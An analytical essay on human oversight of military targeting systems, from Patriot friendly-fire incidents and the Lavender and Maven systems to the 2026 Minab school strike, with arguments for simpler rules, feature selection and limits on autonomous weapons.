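During the invasion of Iraq, overseers made the opposite mistake. Patriot is an American ground-based system that tracks and classifies aircraft and missiles and can fire without waiting for a person. Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft in March and April 2003, killing three aircrew, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. A Patriot also mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed a radar in response.

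Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and apparently destroyed nine Iraqi missiles. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18% of Patriot's engagements, which matches two out of eleven.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, investigated the Patriot missile system and found that its operating protocol was "largely automatic", as quoted in MIT Technology Review. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had known the system since the late 1970s, explains in an essay for the think tank CNAS (2017) that Patriot has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode. Automatic fire makes sense against ballistic missiles, which leave a crew very little time, but thousands of friendly aircraft were also flying over the crews in Iraq.

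A separate British inquiry examined the loss of the British jet, a Tornado. Patriot's software had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars, and the jet had not answered the battery's electronic request for identification. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The inquiry judged that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

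The crew could check very little in that minute. According to SpaceNews, the Board found that the identification systems performed poorly and that the force could not combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. Training made this worse. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing as saying that control officers had spent 12 years concentrating on ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to follow everything else in the air had "atrophied".

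These crews had too few variables, and a second radar track or a working identification signal would have helped them. The number of flights also mattered, as the Defense Science Board pointed out. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot units, giving the units millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare fault could be expected to kill someone.

It is hard to draw a general rule about trust from these two cases. The Vincennes crew already believed something other than what Aegis showed, so an order to trust the machine might have saved Flight 655. The same order would not have helped the Tornado, which might have been saved by an order to doubt the machine.

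### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

Aegis and Patriot crews had minutes to decide because something was flying towards them, while Israeli officers choosing targets in Gaza mostly had a queue of potential targets to work through. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers in +972 Magazine and Local Call. They described Lavender, a system that scored Gaza's residents on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Another system, the Gospel, recommended buildings as targets.

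By their account, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people. The army checked a sample of several hundred, found about 90% of them correct, and then let officers adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer, whose testimony Hill and Gerras used, reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man.

At that rate, one person could check 37,000 names in 206 hours, or about five working weeks. If 10% of the names were wrong, the list contained 3,700 people who did not belong on it. Checking their sex would have removed only the women, because that check could not distinguish a fighter from a policeman or from a man with a fighter's old phone.

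The Israeli military denies this account. It says that it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Later reporting also casts some doubt on the claim that Lavender picked people by itself. In December 2024 The New York Times described officers working from a large database of suspected militants' phone numbers and home addresses, some of it out of date. If that database was Lavender, it was closer to the army's description than to Abraham's, although strikes based on outdated addresses could still kill the wrong people.

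If the officers are right, Lavender is the best wartime example of the argument from complexity, because the software combined many weak signs into one score that nobody could reconstruct in 20 seconds. But the officers also say they were instructed not to look at the evidence, so their experience doesn't show how well they would have done with half an hour for each name. If the army is right, there was no such score, and the risk lay in old records and in how carefully analysts followed the rules. Nobody outside the military has published review logs that would settle the disagreement.

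### Maven and the first day in Iran

American forces used a larger system, Palantir's Maven Smart System, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. It grew out of a 2017 project to sort drone footage. Klare (2026) explains in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that it now combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It can list targets by type, rank them, propose a unit and a weapon for each, and draw up a new list based on damage reports. Anthropic's language model Claude became part of the system in late 2024.

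A commander who once consulted eight or nine systems can therefore see everything on one screen. This is convenient, but when one source is wrong, the commander no longer sees another source's different answer beside it. Maven's error rate in combat is not public. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 or earlier in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad conditions, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. These figures measure object recognition in images, and the software has changed since.

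Maven's main attraction is that it saves staff. The blogger chorrocks writes in *Virtual Intelligence and the Kill Chain* that work that once required 2,000 intelligence analysts now requires 20. The comparison comes from a study by a Georgetown University research centre, which compared the output of an Army corps using Maven in exercises with that of the targeting staff in the 2003 Iraq war. The study doesn't establish that 20 people catch as many mistakes as 2,000.

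O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the number of targets struck in the first 24 hours at more than 1,000. A little arithmetic shows what reviewing them would take:

| Time for each of 1,000 targets | Person-hours | People on duty at all hours for one day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | Fewer than one |
| 10 minutes | 167 | 7 |
| 1 hour | 1,000 | 42 |

Keeping seven people on duty round the clock takes 21 people in eight-hour shifts, one more than the smaller staff of 20. If they did nothing else, 20 people working eight hours each could give each target 9.6 minutes of staff time, and 2,000 people could give each target 16 hours.

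This is evidence against the claim that the volume of targets made careful review impossible. A force that can launch 1,000 strikes in a day can spare 42 reviewers. The pace also fell. Klare reports a White House figure of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, which averages about 340 a day, or 57 person-hours of review at ten minutes each. Planners had also chosen many of the first day's targets long before. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* cites the Israeli military's statement that the two countries had spent "thousands of hours" preparing their lists.

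Officials insist that people stayed in charge. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in March that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that there is very little time to review intelligence and that mistakes will follow. Both statements can be true, but neither comes with a record of how long anyone spent on a target.

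### The school at Minab

One of the first day's targets was the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit it during classes, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

Counts of the dead range from 156 to 180. Early reports gave higher figures. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) gave at least 165, and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) gave at least 175, a figure from the Iranian authorities. *Kill Chain*, by the blogger artificialbureaucracy, gives 175 to 180. The lowest figure, 156, is the Minab prosecutor's final count, which Crust News itemises as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. It is probably the best available because it is later and more detailed than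 the others, although no independent body has confirmed it. Of the 120 pupils killed, 73 were boys, although many reports call Shajareh Tayyebeh a girls' school.

The school shared a block with buildings that the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guard used, and Just Security describes those as a lawful target. The school building had once belonged to the base. Anyone who compared pictures of the site over the years could have seen it change:

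| Year | Change |
|---|---|
| 2015 | A wall separates the school from the base |
| 2015–16 | The school gets its own entrances |
| 2017 | A play area is visible on Google Earth |
| 2019 | An American analyst flags the changes |
| 2022 | More walls separate a clinic from the buildings around it |

The Washington Post worked out most of these dates from satellite images. The Los Angeles Times reported the analyst's note in an investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The analyst recorded the change in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database, so the warning never reached the commanders. Other people reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry.

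That entry was in a system that the Defense Intelligence Agency maintains. Every location in it has a number and an agency responsible for keeping it current. A person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that responsibility for Minab probably lay with either the Defense Intelligence Agency or Central Command's intelligence staff, who may have been overwhelmed by the volume of data. The underlying database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years late.

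Accounts differ on how the building was listed in the entry. The Los Angeles Times investigation describes it as a naval facility. One of the Post's sources understood it was listed as a factory, and another knew of an arms depot in the same area. Central Command officers then produced coordinates from the old data, according to a New York Times report on the military's preliminary findings, cited by Human Rights Watch.

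There was another chance to catch the mistake. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that reviewers normally check such targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for software to compare new satellite images with old ones. Military doctrine also provides for target vetting, a separate, optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence. The Decoder says it remains unclear whether anyone ordered this check. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable to skip it on the first day of a campaign.

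### The dispute over AI's part

Critics at first suspected that Maven or Claude had picked out the school. Albergotti, citing former officials and people familiar with the campaign, instead writes that thousands of human analysts compiled the target lists over many years and missed the changes on the ground. By this account, an AI system would have been unlikely to make the same error, because a simple internet search turned up the school.

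The first half of this claim is well supported. A former senior defence official told The Washington Post that it would be surprising if the facility had not already been on a target list, and officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. The second half is weaker, because the system already included software that could have searched the internet. Either nobody used it to check the building or it didn't report what it found.

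Software can also carry forward earlier human errors. According to The Washington Post, Maven suggested targets, issued coordinates and ranked the targets by importance during the planning. If it handled the Minab entry, it may have given a neglected record precise coordinates and a high priority. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI amplifies failures it did not create. Crootof's *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026) holds the Pentagon mainly responsible and cites two American strikes in Afghanistan, one in 2015 that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility and one in 2021 that killed ten civilians.

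The military's own investigators apparently blame both. Crust News, an outlet openly hostile to the administration, cites a Bloomberg report of 15 October that the investigators, in unpublished findings, blamed flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and overreliance on AI. Without the text of the findings, "overreliance" could mean that officers accepted Maven's list unread, or that the command had cut the analysts who would have read it.

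### One stale entry

The decision to strike at Minab depended on one fact, whether the building was still military, and the database was wrong about it. A reviewer who could weigh a thousand variables would have approved the same strike from the same file. Nothing in the public record suggests that the reviewers failed because the case had too many variables, so the argument from complexity does not seem to explain their failure.

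More reviewers would not have helped much either. If each reviewer has an even chance of noticing an outdated entry, three who work independently will all miss it one time in eight. But if all three read the same label and look at the same picture, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the chance that they all miss it stays close to one in two.

The age of the picture does not fully explain the error. According to The New York Times, the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. By then the wall and the entrances were in place and the play area had been visible for two years. If that date is right, the evidence was in the image, but to notice it the reviewers needed either an older image for comparison or a reason to doubt the label. The Vincennes crew likewise had a correct altitude reading but had trouble using it after someone had called the aircraft a "fighter".

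The number of entries does add complexity at an earlier stage. The database holds thousands of locations, and planners added hundreds more in the weeks before the war. Rechecking 10,000 entries once a year at half an hour each would take 5,000 hours, about three analysts' full-time work. An organisation can hire people to do this, but the Pentagon had let the workforce shrink. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, recalled in the Los Angeles Times investigation that by 2017 it was hard to find anyone to fill targeting jobs.

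The school was among a thousand other targets, and a defender of the argument from complexity could fairly answer that nobody can give each one the attention that journalists later gave to Minab. But the ten minutes per target in the arithmetic above is enough to open a recent satellite image and a public map. An investigation should establish whether the reviewers had ten minutes and whether they used them.

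### The investigation and Congress

By early December 2026 the Pentagon had still not published the findings of its investigation into the Iran school strike. Reuters first reported on 5 March that military investigators thought American forces were probably responsible (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In July more than two dozen senators demanded that the Pentagon release the results within a week. The same month, CNN reported on the intelligence review that normally follows such a strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* describes the review as delayed, while Crust News reports that nobody had ordered it. In October, according to Bloomberg, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff that the nearly finished report would be withheld until after the November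 elections. According to O'Connor, it was still unreleased on 26 November.

The most detailed public judgement comes from a United Nations fact-finding mission. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that in September the mission rejected the idea that missiles meant for the base had gone astray, and concluded that the United States had aimed at the school building. It found reasonable grounds to believe that this was the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The United States could have aimed at the building without knowing it was a school, but the mission held that the school was "clearly identifiable" and that the failure to update the database went beyond negligence. The State Department does not consider the report credible.

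At a congressional hearing on 16 September, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reviews several legislative proposals for safeguards. Human Rights Watch lists older procedural safeguards, including multiple intelligence sources, teams that advised on the civilian surroundings, and confirmation that a target was lawful before anyone approved a strike. ProPublica reports that the Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm ended in 2025, before the war, so there were already fewer people checking targets when the number of targets rose.

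### Faster targets and weaker restraint

Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky, two Israeli scholars of international law, argue that faster target production erodes restraint, a problem that would remain even if review caught every unlawful target. When each target took weeks of work, the shortage of targets limited how much a force could destroy, even if the law allowed more. Software removes that limit without replacing it.

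The proportionality test in the law of war applies to one attack at a time and compares the expected harm to civilians with the expected military advantage. Suppose that every strike in a campaign is lawful and that each kills one civilian on average. If the staff can find 10,000 targets instead of 100, the campaign will kill about 10,000 civilians instead of about 100. An overseer who reviews target nominations one by one could approve every one correctly without ever considering whether the campaign as a whole justifies the harm it does.

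According to Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, Israel used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza. After the army activated its target-producing system in 2021, he said, the system generated 100 a day, and forces attacked half of them. The daily figures come from wartime, when any army attacks more, so the software can't account for the whole increase.

The Iran war offers some further support. O'Connor cites an Axios report that by July Admiral Cooper was telling Washington that the list of designated targets "had been mostly exhausted", yet the war went on. Feldstein thinks leaders had confused the speed and scale of their strikes with victory. This is consistent with Shany and Shereshevsky's claim, but American commanders also ran short of targets in Korea and Afghanistan, long before Maven. Commanders might also use the extra choice of targets to strike only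 where civilians are few, if they set the software to look for such targets.

### Errors nobody counts

All these cases became known because they ended badly. Suppose reviewers in one headquarters receive 100 bad target nominations and reject 99, while reviewers in another receive one and approve it. Each headquarters produces one disaster, so they look the same from outside, although the first caught 99 percent of its bad nominations and the second caught none. The US military has not published how many nominations its officers rejected in Iran, or how many of the rejected ones were mistaken.

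Secrecy also hides which strikes used AI. A spokesperson told Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, that the US military has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in particular strikes. The question was about a US air strike in Iraq in February 2024 that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. An official had said at the time that the strikes used AI targeting, and the military later sent his family a letter of condolence. If no record shows which strikes used AI, nobody can compare error rates with and without it.

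The two older cases have official inquiries because the Navy and the Army recorded what their systems tracked and published at least a summary. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a person or a machine decides. In Lewis's experience, civilian casualties often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and a machine that copies the existing process will make the same mistake sooner.

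## Fewer variables: feature selection, simple rules and limits on use

If a decision has too many variables for a person to supervise, one remedy is to simplify it. Analysts can discard some variables, engineers can replace a complicated model with a short rule, and commanders can restrict where and against what a machine may act. Each method leaves something out, and it helps the overseer only if what it leaves out is safe to ignore.

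### Choosing which variables to keep

Feature selection keeps some of the variables that describe a case and discards the rest. Banks, Gamblin and Hutchinson (2020), in *Training Fast and Frugal Heuristics in Military Decision Making*, did this for a British infantry task. A platoon commander has to secure a road junction so that a convoy can pass, and can attack, defend, withdraw or call for outside firepower. The team listed 14 cues that might affect the choice, such as the enemy's strength. Each had a good and a bad value, which allows 2^14 = 16,384 situations. The team then cut the list in four steps:

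1. It wrote 32 briefings that varied the cues independently of one another. Six instructors at the Infantry Battle School rated each course of action in each briefing from 1 (definitely incorrect) to 6 (definitely correct).
2. It used regression to estimate how strongly each cue influenced the ratings, and ranked the cues.
3. It took the top cue and found the instructors' most common response to each of its values. For the decision to attack, the top cue was the platoon's own approach. Instructors strongly favoured attacking when the approach was good, and favoured it only moderately when the approach was poor.
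4. It added the next cue and counted how many of the instructors' decisions the rule now matched. It stopped when another cue would have improved the match very little or made the rule too complicated.

Three cues remained: the approach, the enemy's strength and civilians. They combine into only eight situations, and the resulting rule matched about 80% of the instructors' decisions.

Banks and colleagues then tried the rule on 58 officer cadets and junior officers. One group learned it in about two hours, and the other used the Army's standard analytical method. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, which the team measured as closeness to the instructors' ratings. The group with the rule reported less mental demand, but no less time pressure or effort. The results are encouraging for a rule that ignores 11 of 14 cues, but each person judged only three briefings after training,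 so the trial could have missed a real difference. The test briefings also came from the 32 that the team had used to build the rule, so the result is weak evidence of how well it works in unfamiliar situations.

Software can do the same with longer lists. *Feature and Variable Selection in Classification* (Karper, 2018) describes forward selection, which starts with no variables and repeatedly adds the one that most improves the model. To choose five of the 30 facts in the strike nomination, the software tries 140 models (30 + 29 + 28 + 27 + 26) instead of testing all 142,506 possible sets of five.

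This shortcut can miss variables that matter only in combination. Suppose friendly lorries use their headlamps only on days when a secret order tells them to, which is half of all days. Enemy drivers don't know the order and guess. You can't identify a lorry from its headlamps alone or from the order alone, but a lorry that breaks the order must be hostile. Forward selection may discard both variables, because neither improves the model when added alone. Backward elimination starts with all the variables and removes the least useful one at a time. It would probably keep the pair, but it needs enough data to fit a model with every variable in it. The infantry study had too little data to check every pair of cues, because 14 cues form 91 pairs and 32 briefings are too few to estimate 91 effects separately.

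Feature selection can also remove useful duplicates. When two radars track the same aircraft, averaging their independent readings cuts the typical error by about 29%. The second radar also gives the crew a way to notice that one radar is wrong, which the Patriot crews in Iraq lacked.

### Merging variables into summaries

Analysts can also merge variables instead of discarding them. The best-known method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of the variables that varies most from case to case, then the next such sum, and so on. Analysts keep the first few. Thirty facts about a building might become three scores, one of which might combine phone contacts, night deliveries and distance from a road.

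A selected variable keeps its plain meaning. An officer who reads "school within 300 metres: no" can check it on a map, but one who reads "second component: 1.7" can't check it against anything outside the computer. Some summaries of several variables also keep a plain meaning, such as a lorry's position worked out from ten sensors, which a patrol could confirm.

The method also gives more weight to variables that vary a lot, which are not always the important ones. A yes/no fact that is true with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 if the fact is true half the time. For a fact that is true once in 20,000 cases, such as "this is a hospital", the variance is about 0.00005, or 5,000 times smaller. Analysts often rescale the variables to correct for this, but the standard method still does not factor in how each variable bears on the decision.

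Autoencoders, neural networks that compress data through a narrow middle layer and learn to rebuild the original from it, have a similar bias. Karper explains that keeping a common pattern in the compressed version reduces the error more than keeping a rare one. A network could therefore rebuild almost every nomination well but lose the rare patterns that identify hospitals.

### Marwala's trade-off

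A model can be simple because it has few variables or because it combines them in a simple way. A weighted sum of 30 facts has 31 adjustable numbers, one weight per fact plus a constant. A complete table for five yes/no facts has 32, one for each combination. The two models are about equally complicated, but the sum can't represent how facts interact, and the table leaves out 25 of the 30 facts.

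*Relative rationality* (Marwala, 2019) describes a trade-off between the dimension of the data and the complexity of the model, defined as the number of adjustable values in it. Variables of marginal relevance make the model needlessly complex and less effective. The best compromises form a frontier, along which a designer can improve one quantity only by giving up some of the other. Marwala argues that choosing a point on this frontier is subjective, like an aircraft designer's choice between a stronger frame and lower fuel consumption.

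Calling the choice of how many variables to use "subjective" is partly too strong, because engineers can test models on data held back from training and reject those that predict badly. But if two models each get 94% of cases right, and one makes its mistakes on hospitals while the other makes them on missile launchers, somebody has to decide which mistake is worse. An engineer who sets the number of variables may make that decision without the commander knowing.

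### Three questions at a checkpoint

Another approach is to give people a rule short enough to apply themselves. Keller and Katsikopoulos designed one in *On the role of psychological heuristics in operational research* for soldiers who must decide whether an approaching vehicle carries a suicide bomber. Soldiers often got this wrong. Gregory (2019) reports in *Dangerous feelings* that troops at coalition checkpoints in Iraq at one point killed or wounded an average of one civilian a day.

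NATO's guidance in Afghanistan listed five steps: shout, show a weapon, fire a warning shot, fire at the grille or tyres, and destroy the vehicle. It did not specify when to move from one to the next. After new orders to protect civilians, deaths from close air support, where senior officers approved the use of force, fell from 359 in 2009 to 187 in 2011. Deaths in encounters where individual soldiers decided stayed almost level, at 36 in 2009 and 38 in 2011.

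The proposed rule has three questions:

1. Does the vehicle contain more than one person? If so, treat it as not hostile.
2. If the driver is alone, does the driver slow down, stop or move aside when told to? If not, treat the vehicle as hostile.
3. If the driver complies, is there any other sign of a threat, such as a match with an intelligence report? If so, treat the vehicle as hostile, and otherwise as not hostile.

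The first question is based on the experts' view that insurgents would not waste two bombers on one car. The Science News article *Decision tree for soldiers could reduce civilian deaths* reports that Keller and Katsikopoulos interviewed eight German soldiers with experience of checkpoints in Kosovo or combat in Afghanistan.

The pair then applied the rule to 1,060 incident reports from Afghanistan between 2004 and 2009, which WikiLeaks had published. Seven described successful suicide attacks. The other 1,053 involved harmless vehicles:

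| Harmless vehicles | Number | Civilians soldiers killed or injured | Civilians the rule would class as hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than one occupant | 890 | 183 | 0 |
| Lone driver, did not comply | 74 | 10 | 74 |
| Lone driver, complied | 85 | 8 | 0 |
| Lone driver, complied, other threat signs | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 1,053 | 204 | 78 |

Keller and Katsikopoulos conclude that the rule would have cut civilian casualties by 62%, from 204 to 78. The arithmetic is right, but the two totals measure different things. The first counts people whom soldiers killed or injured, while the second counts people the rule would have misclassified, not all of whom soldiers would necessarily have shot.

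On rough assumptions, the rule looks much better than what soldiers did, with between 40% and 94% fewer casualties. If soldiers had treated the 78 flagged drivers as they did in reality and had harmed nobody else, there would have been 13 casualties, a fall of 94%. In a less favourable case, they would have shot all 78 and still fired warning shots at the 975 vehicles the rule cleared. Incidents that ended with warning shots produced 33 casualties in 733 cases, which suggests about 44 more casualties among the cleared vehicles, for a total of 122 and a fall of 40%.

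The test's one real strength as evidence is that Keller and Katsikopoulos built the rule before they obtained the reports, so they could not have fitted it to them. But old reports can't show how soldiers would use the rule. They probably include some details that became clear only after the shooting, whereas a soldier has to count the people in a moving car through a dusty windscreen. They also leave out every encounter that went no further than shouting.

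The reports contain even less evidence about attackers. All seven bombers were alone, but even if 35% of bombers travelled with others, seven out of seven would be alone about one time in twenty. The reports of those attacks do not record whether the driver complied or showed other signs of a threat, so nobody can calculate how many of the bombers the rule would have caught. Keller told Science News that for a drug, the next step would be a clinical trial.

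### Models simple enough to read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in a 2019 article that researchers should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. Rudin objects that the explanations come from a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the imitation were perfect, the original would be unnecessary, and if it is imperfect, it is sometimes wrong about what the original does. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict reoffending. A rule of a few lines, based on age, sex and previous offences, predicted about as well.

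Rudin argues that readable models usually give up little or no accuracy when the variables have a natural meaning. Studies that Keller and Katsikopoulos review partly support this. They compared short rules with standard statistical methods on cases that neither had seen before:

| Problems | Best short rule | Best statistical method |
|---|---|---|
| 20 sets of paired choices | 76% | 76% |
| 51 sets of paired choices | 78% | 79% |
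| 30 sets of classifications, 15% of the data for training | 75% | 76% |
| 30 sets of classifications, 85% of the data for training | 78% | 82% |

Short rules do relatively well when data are scarce because a flexible model then fits chance patterns along with real ones. With plenty of data, the more complicated method is more accurate. Its four-point lead in the last row would mean 400 fewer mistakes in 10,000 nominations. Accuracy also varied widely between data sets. In the 51-set study, the best short rule was right 92% of the time on one set and 40% on another. Most of these data came from civilian fields, and the statistical methods are much older than current AI.

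At Camp Sibert in Alabama, a short rule found all the unexploded munitions among 216 buried objects and wrongly flagged 3% of the harmless ones. A more complicated method, the support vector machine, did no better.

Simple rules are harder to apply to images. Even a small picture of 480 by 640 pixels has 307,200 values, and no three-question rule can recognise a missile launcher from them. A force could use a neural network to identify the objects and a readable rule to decide what to do about them, but the network's mistakes would carry over into those decisions.

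In the apartment-price experiments, people who could read the model's formula were no better at catching its errors. That is evidence about overseers who handle one case after another, but someone can also examine all of a short rule beforehand. Three yes/no questions allow eight cases, and a military lawyer could discuss all of them in an afternoon. The lawyer would notice that the checkpoint rule treats a lone driver who fails to stop as hostile, even if the driver is deaf or has faulty brakes. That branch produces 74 of the rule's 78 false alarms.

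### Limiting targets, area and time

The number of cases also depends on where a machine is used. Suppose standing orders fix 12 of the 30 facts in a strike nomination, for instance by ruling out schools within 300 metres and photographs more than six hours old. The other 18 facts allow 2^18 = 262,144 cases, down from about 1.07 billion. Ten officers working 40 hours a week, at a minute per case, could review them all in 11 weeks. Testing also becomes more reliable, because test cases are more likely to resemble those the machine will handle.

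The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes limits of this kind for autonomous weapons. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the ICRC reasons that the user of such a weapon doesn't know exactly what it will strike, or when and where, so the user must judge in advance whether every strike it might make would be lawful. The ICRC considers this possible only under "strict constraints" on the variables that apply to the weapon and its surroundings.

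The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users can't sufficiently predict or explain. It wants other autonomous weapons used only where there are no civilians or civilian objects, with limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of use. It also wants human supervision and a way to switch the weapon off. Its *Autonomous weapons* suggests restricting targets to objects that are military by nature, such as warships and radars. This would exclude a building that is military only because of how soldiers use it, since its status can change while its appearance stays the same.

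Limits on a weapon's search area and search time multiply each other's effect. Suppose one civilian vehicle an hour enters each 100 square kilometres of desert. If a weapon searches 100 square kilometres for nine hours, about as long as Israel's radar-hunting Harpy NG can stay in the air, an average of nine civilian vehicles will enter its search area. If it searches four square kilometres for half an hour, the average is 0.02.

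Armed forces already accept many such limits. *Increasing complexity* (Kayser and Pletsch, 2023), a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, explains why guns such as Phalanx, which shoot down incoming missiles, have raised fewer concerns than newer weapons. Such systems typically stay in a fixed position beside their user and fire at a simple kind of target, so the user can understand what might trigger them and notice when the surroundings change. Kayser and Pletsch think users don't need to understand every internal detail, just as drivers don't need to understand combustion. They also note that some weapons offer a few preset modes, while others require the user to set limits for each mission, which makes the user think about the mission.

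This is the kind of advance control that Wood defends, with the limits written down. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* takes the stricter view that human input at earlier stages can't substitute for control while the weapon is in use, and that machines may have to work at human speed.

The committee's 2026 paper excludes decision-support systems, which leaves a large gap where supervision is concerned. Its proposal would therefore not cover Maven or Lavender, although a commander could still apply similar limits to them. Limits also reduce the force's military advantage somewhat. The committee observes that armed forces are developing swarms and widening the range of targets and situations in which they use autonomous weapons.

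### Matching human control to the weapon

Daniele Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher, think that no single standard of human control suits every weapon. They adapt a scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

| Level | What the machine does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out the attack | Selects the target and starts the attack |
| 2 | Suggests targets | Chooses which to attack |
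| 3 | Selects a target | Must approve it before the attack |
| 4 | Selects and attacks | Watches and can veto |
| 5 | Selects and attacks | Sets the mission's goals and has no further part |

If-then rules connect each weapon to a level. The "if" part covers what the weapon is for, where it will operate and how it works. For example, if a weapon only defends against objects such as missiles, and its surroundings are orderly enough, level 4 is sufficient. If it can loiter, learn or act in a swarm, the rules generally call for level 1 or 2. Those levels are also the default for any weapon that states have not agreed to treat as an exception. Amoroso and Tamburrini reject level 5 unless the limits on area and time are so tight that the user in effect chooses the target.

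British experience with the Brimstone missile fits this scheme. An early version could search for targets by itself inside an area its operator had marked. That conflicted with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a version that let a person pick the target with a laser.

Under the scheme, diplomats could negotiate a short list of cases one at a time instead of arguing about the word "meaningful". But the exceptions require international agreement, and in November states could not even agree to negotiate a treaty.

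The levels also describe a person's formal role rather than what that person can check. Software that suggests targets for a person to choose from is at level 2, one of the two strictest. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each name that Lavender supplies could fit that description. Amoroso and Tamburrini recognise the problem and add requirements for training and for systems that explain their recommendations, but the laboratory evidence that explanations help is mixed.

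### When the missing variable matters

Any reduction in the number of variables can remove the fact that decides a case. One report in the checkpoint data describes a white Toyota that drove too fast towards soldiers in Kandahar province and ignored several orders to stop. Intelligence had warned of a bomber in a Toyota. The soldiers fired and wounded both people in the car, one of them a child. Under the three-question rule, they would have held fire because the car had two occupants. The same rule would also have cleared a bomber who brought a passenger, because a soldier who sees two people never reaches the question about intelligence.

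A partial solution is to keep some facts even when statistical feature selection would drop them. The presence of a hospital or school, for example, can act as a veto that stops the strike on its own. Each veto adds only one case for a reviewer to understand, instead of doubling the number of cases as another yes-or-no variable would. With 12 vetoes and five other yes-or-no facts to weigh, the reviewer has to understand 12 reasons to stop and 32 combinations, rather than 2^17 = 131,072 cases.

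A veto works only if the fact behind it is correct. A ban on striking schools would not have saved the one at Minab, which the target database listed as something else. A stricter rule could also stop a nomination when information is missing or outdated. If each of the 12 facts is out of date in 5% of nominations, independently of the others, this rule would stop 1 − 0.95^12 = 46% of nominations for checking. A headquarters that can choose when to attack can tolerate these delays better than a crew under fire.

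Nobody can write a veto for an unforeseen danger. Banks and colleagues ask whether it is acceptable to train people to ignore most of the information they have, and they suggest using short rules alongside the fuller process. An officer could apply the rule first and then check the facts it ignored for anything alarming. This takes back some of the time saved, but looking for one alarming fact is easier than weighing all the facts together.

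### An enemy who knows the rule

A simple rule is also easy for an enemy to learn. If insurgents notice that soldiers wave through every car with two people in it, they can use two people in a car attack. Soldiers could adapt the rule to the new data, as Keller and Katsikopoulos point out, but that data would consist of successful attacks.

A better reply is that the rule still limits the enemy, because if each attack needs two willing bombers, the same number of volunteers can carry out only half as many attacks. This argument fails if the bomber brings a hostage or a passenger who doesn't know about the bomb. Soldiers could also search some of the cleared cars at random, so that no disguise guarantees a way through.

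An enemy can search complicated models for weaknesses too. With a short rule, the owners can at least see how an enemy might evade it. They know, for example, that the checkpoint rule ignores everything else about a car with two occupants. The owners of a network with millions of adjustable values may learn of a weakness only when someone exploits it.

An enemy can use the same tactics against limits on use. An enemy who knows that a weapon attacks only radars can park a mobile radar beside a school. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), an earlier edition of the committee's paper, warns that hacking, false signals and other deception make autonomous weapons less reliable in war than in peacetime. A short mission in a small area leaves an enemy less time to arrange such a trap, but the user still needs a way to detect changes in the surroundings.

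### Proportionality and numbers

Some legal judgements may not reduce to a few variables. The proportionality test forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military advantage, and both the harm and the advantage have many parts. Suppose planners expect each of two strikes to kill three civilians, and one would also cut off a town's water. A program that counts only deaths would give both strikes the same score. Models for estimating collateral damage have often left out secondary explosions and longer-term effects such as the loss of water.

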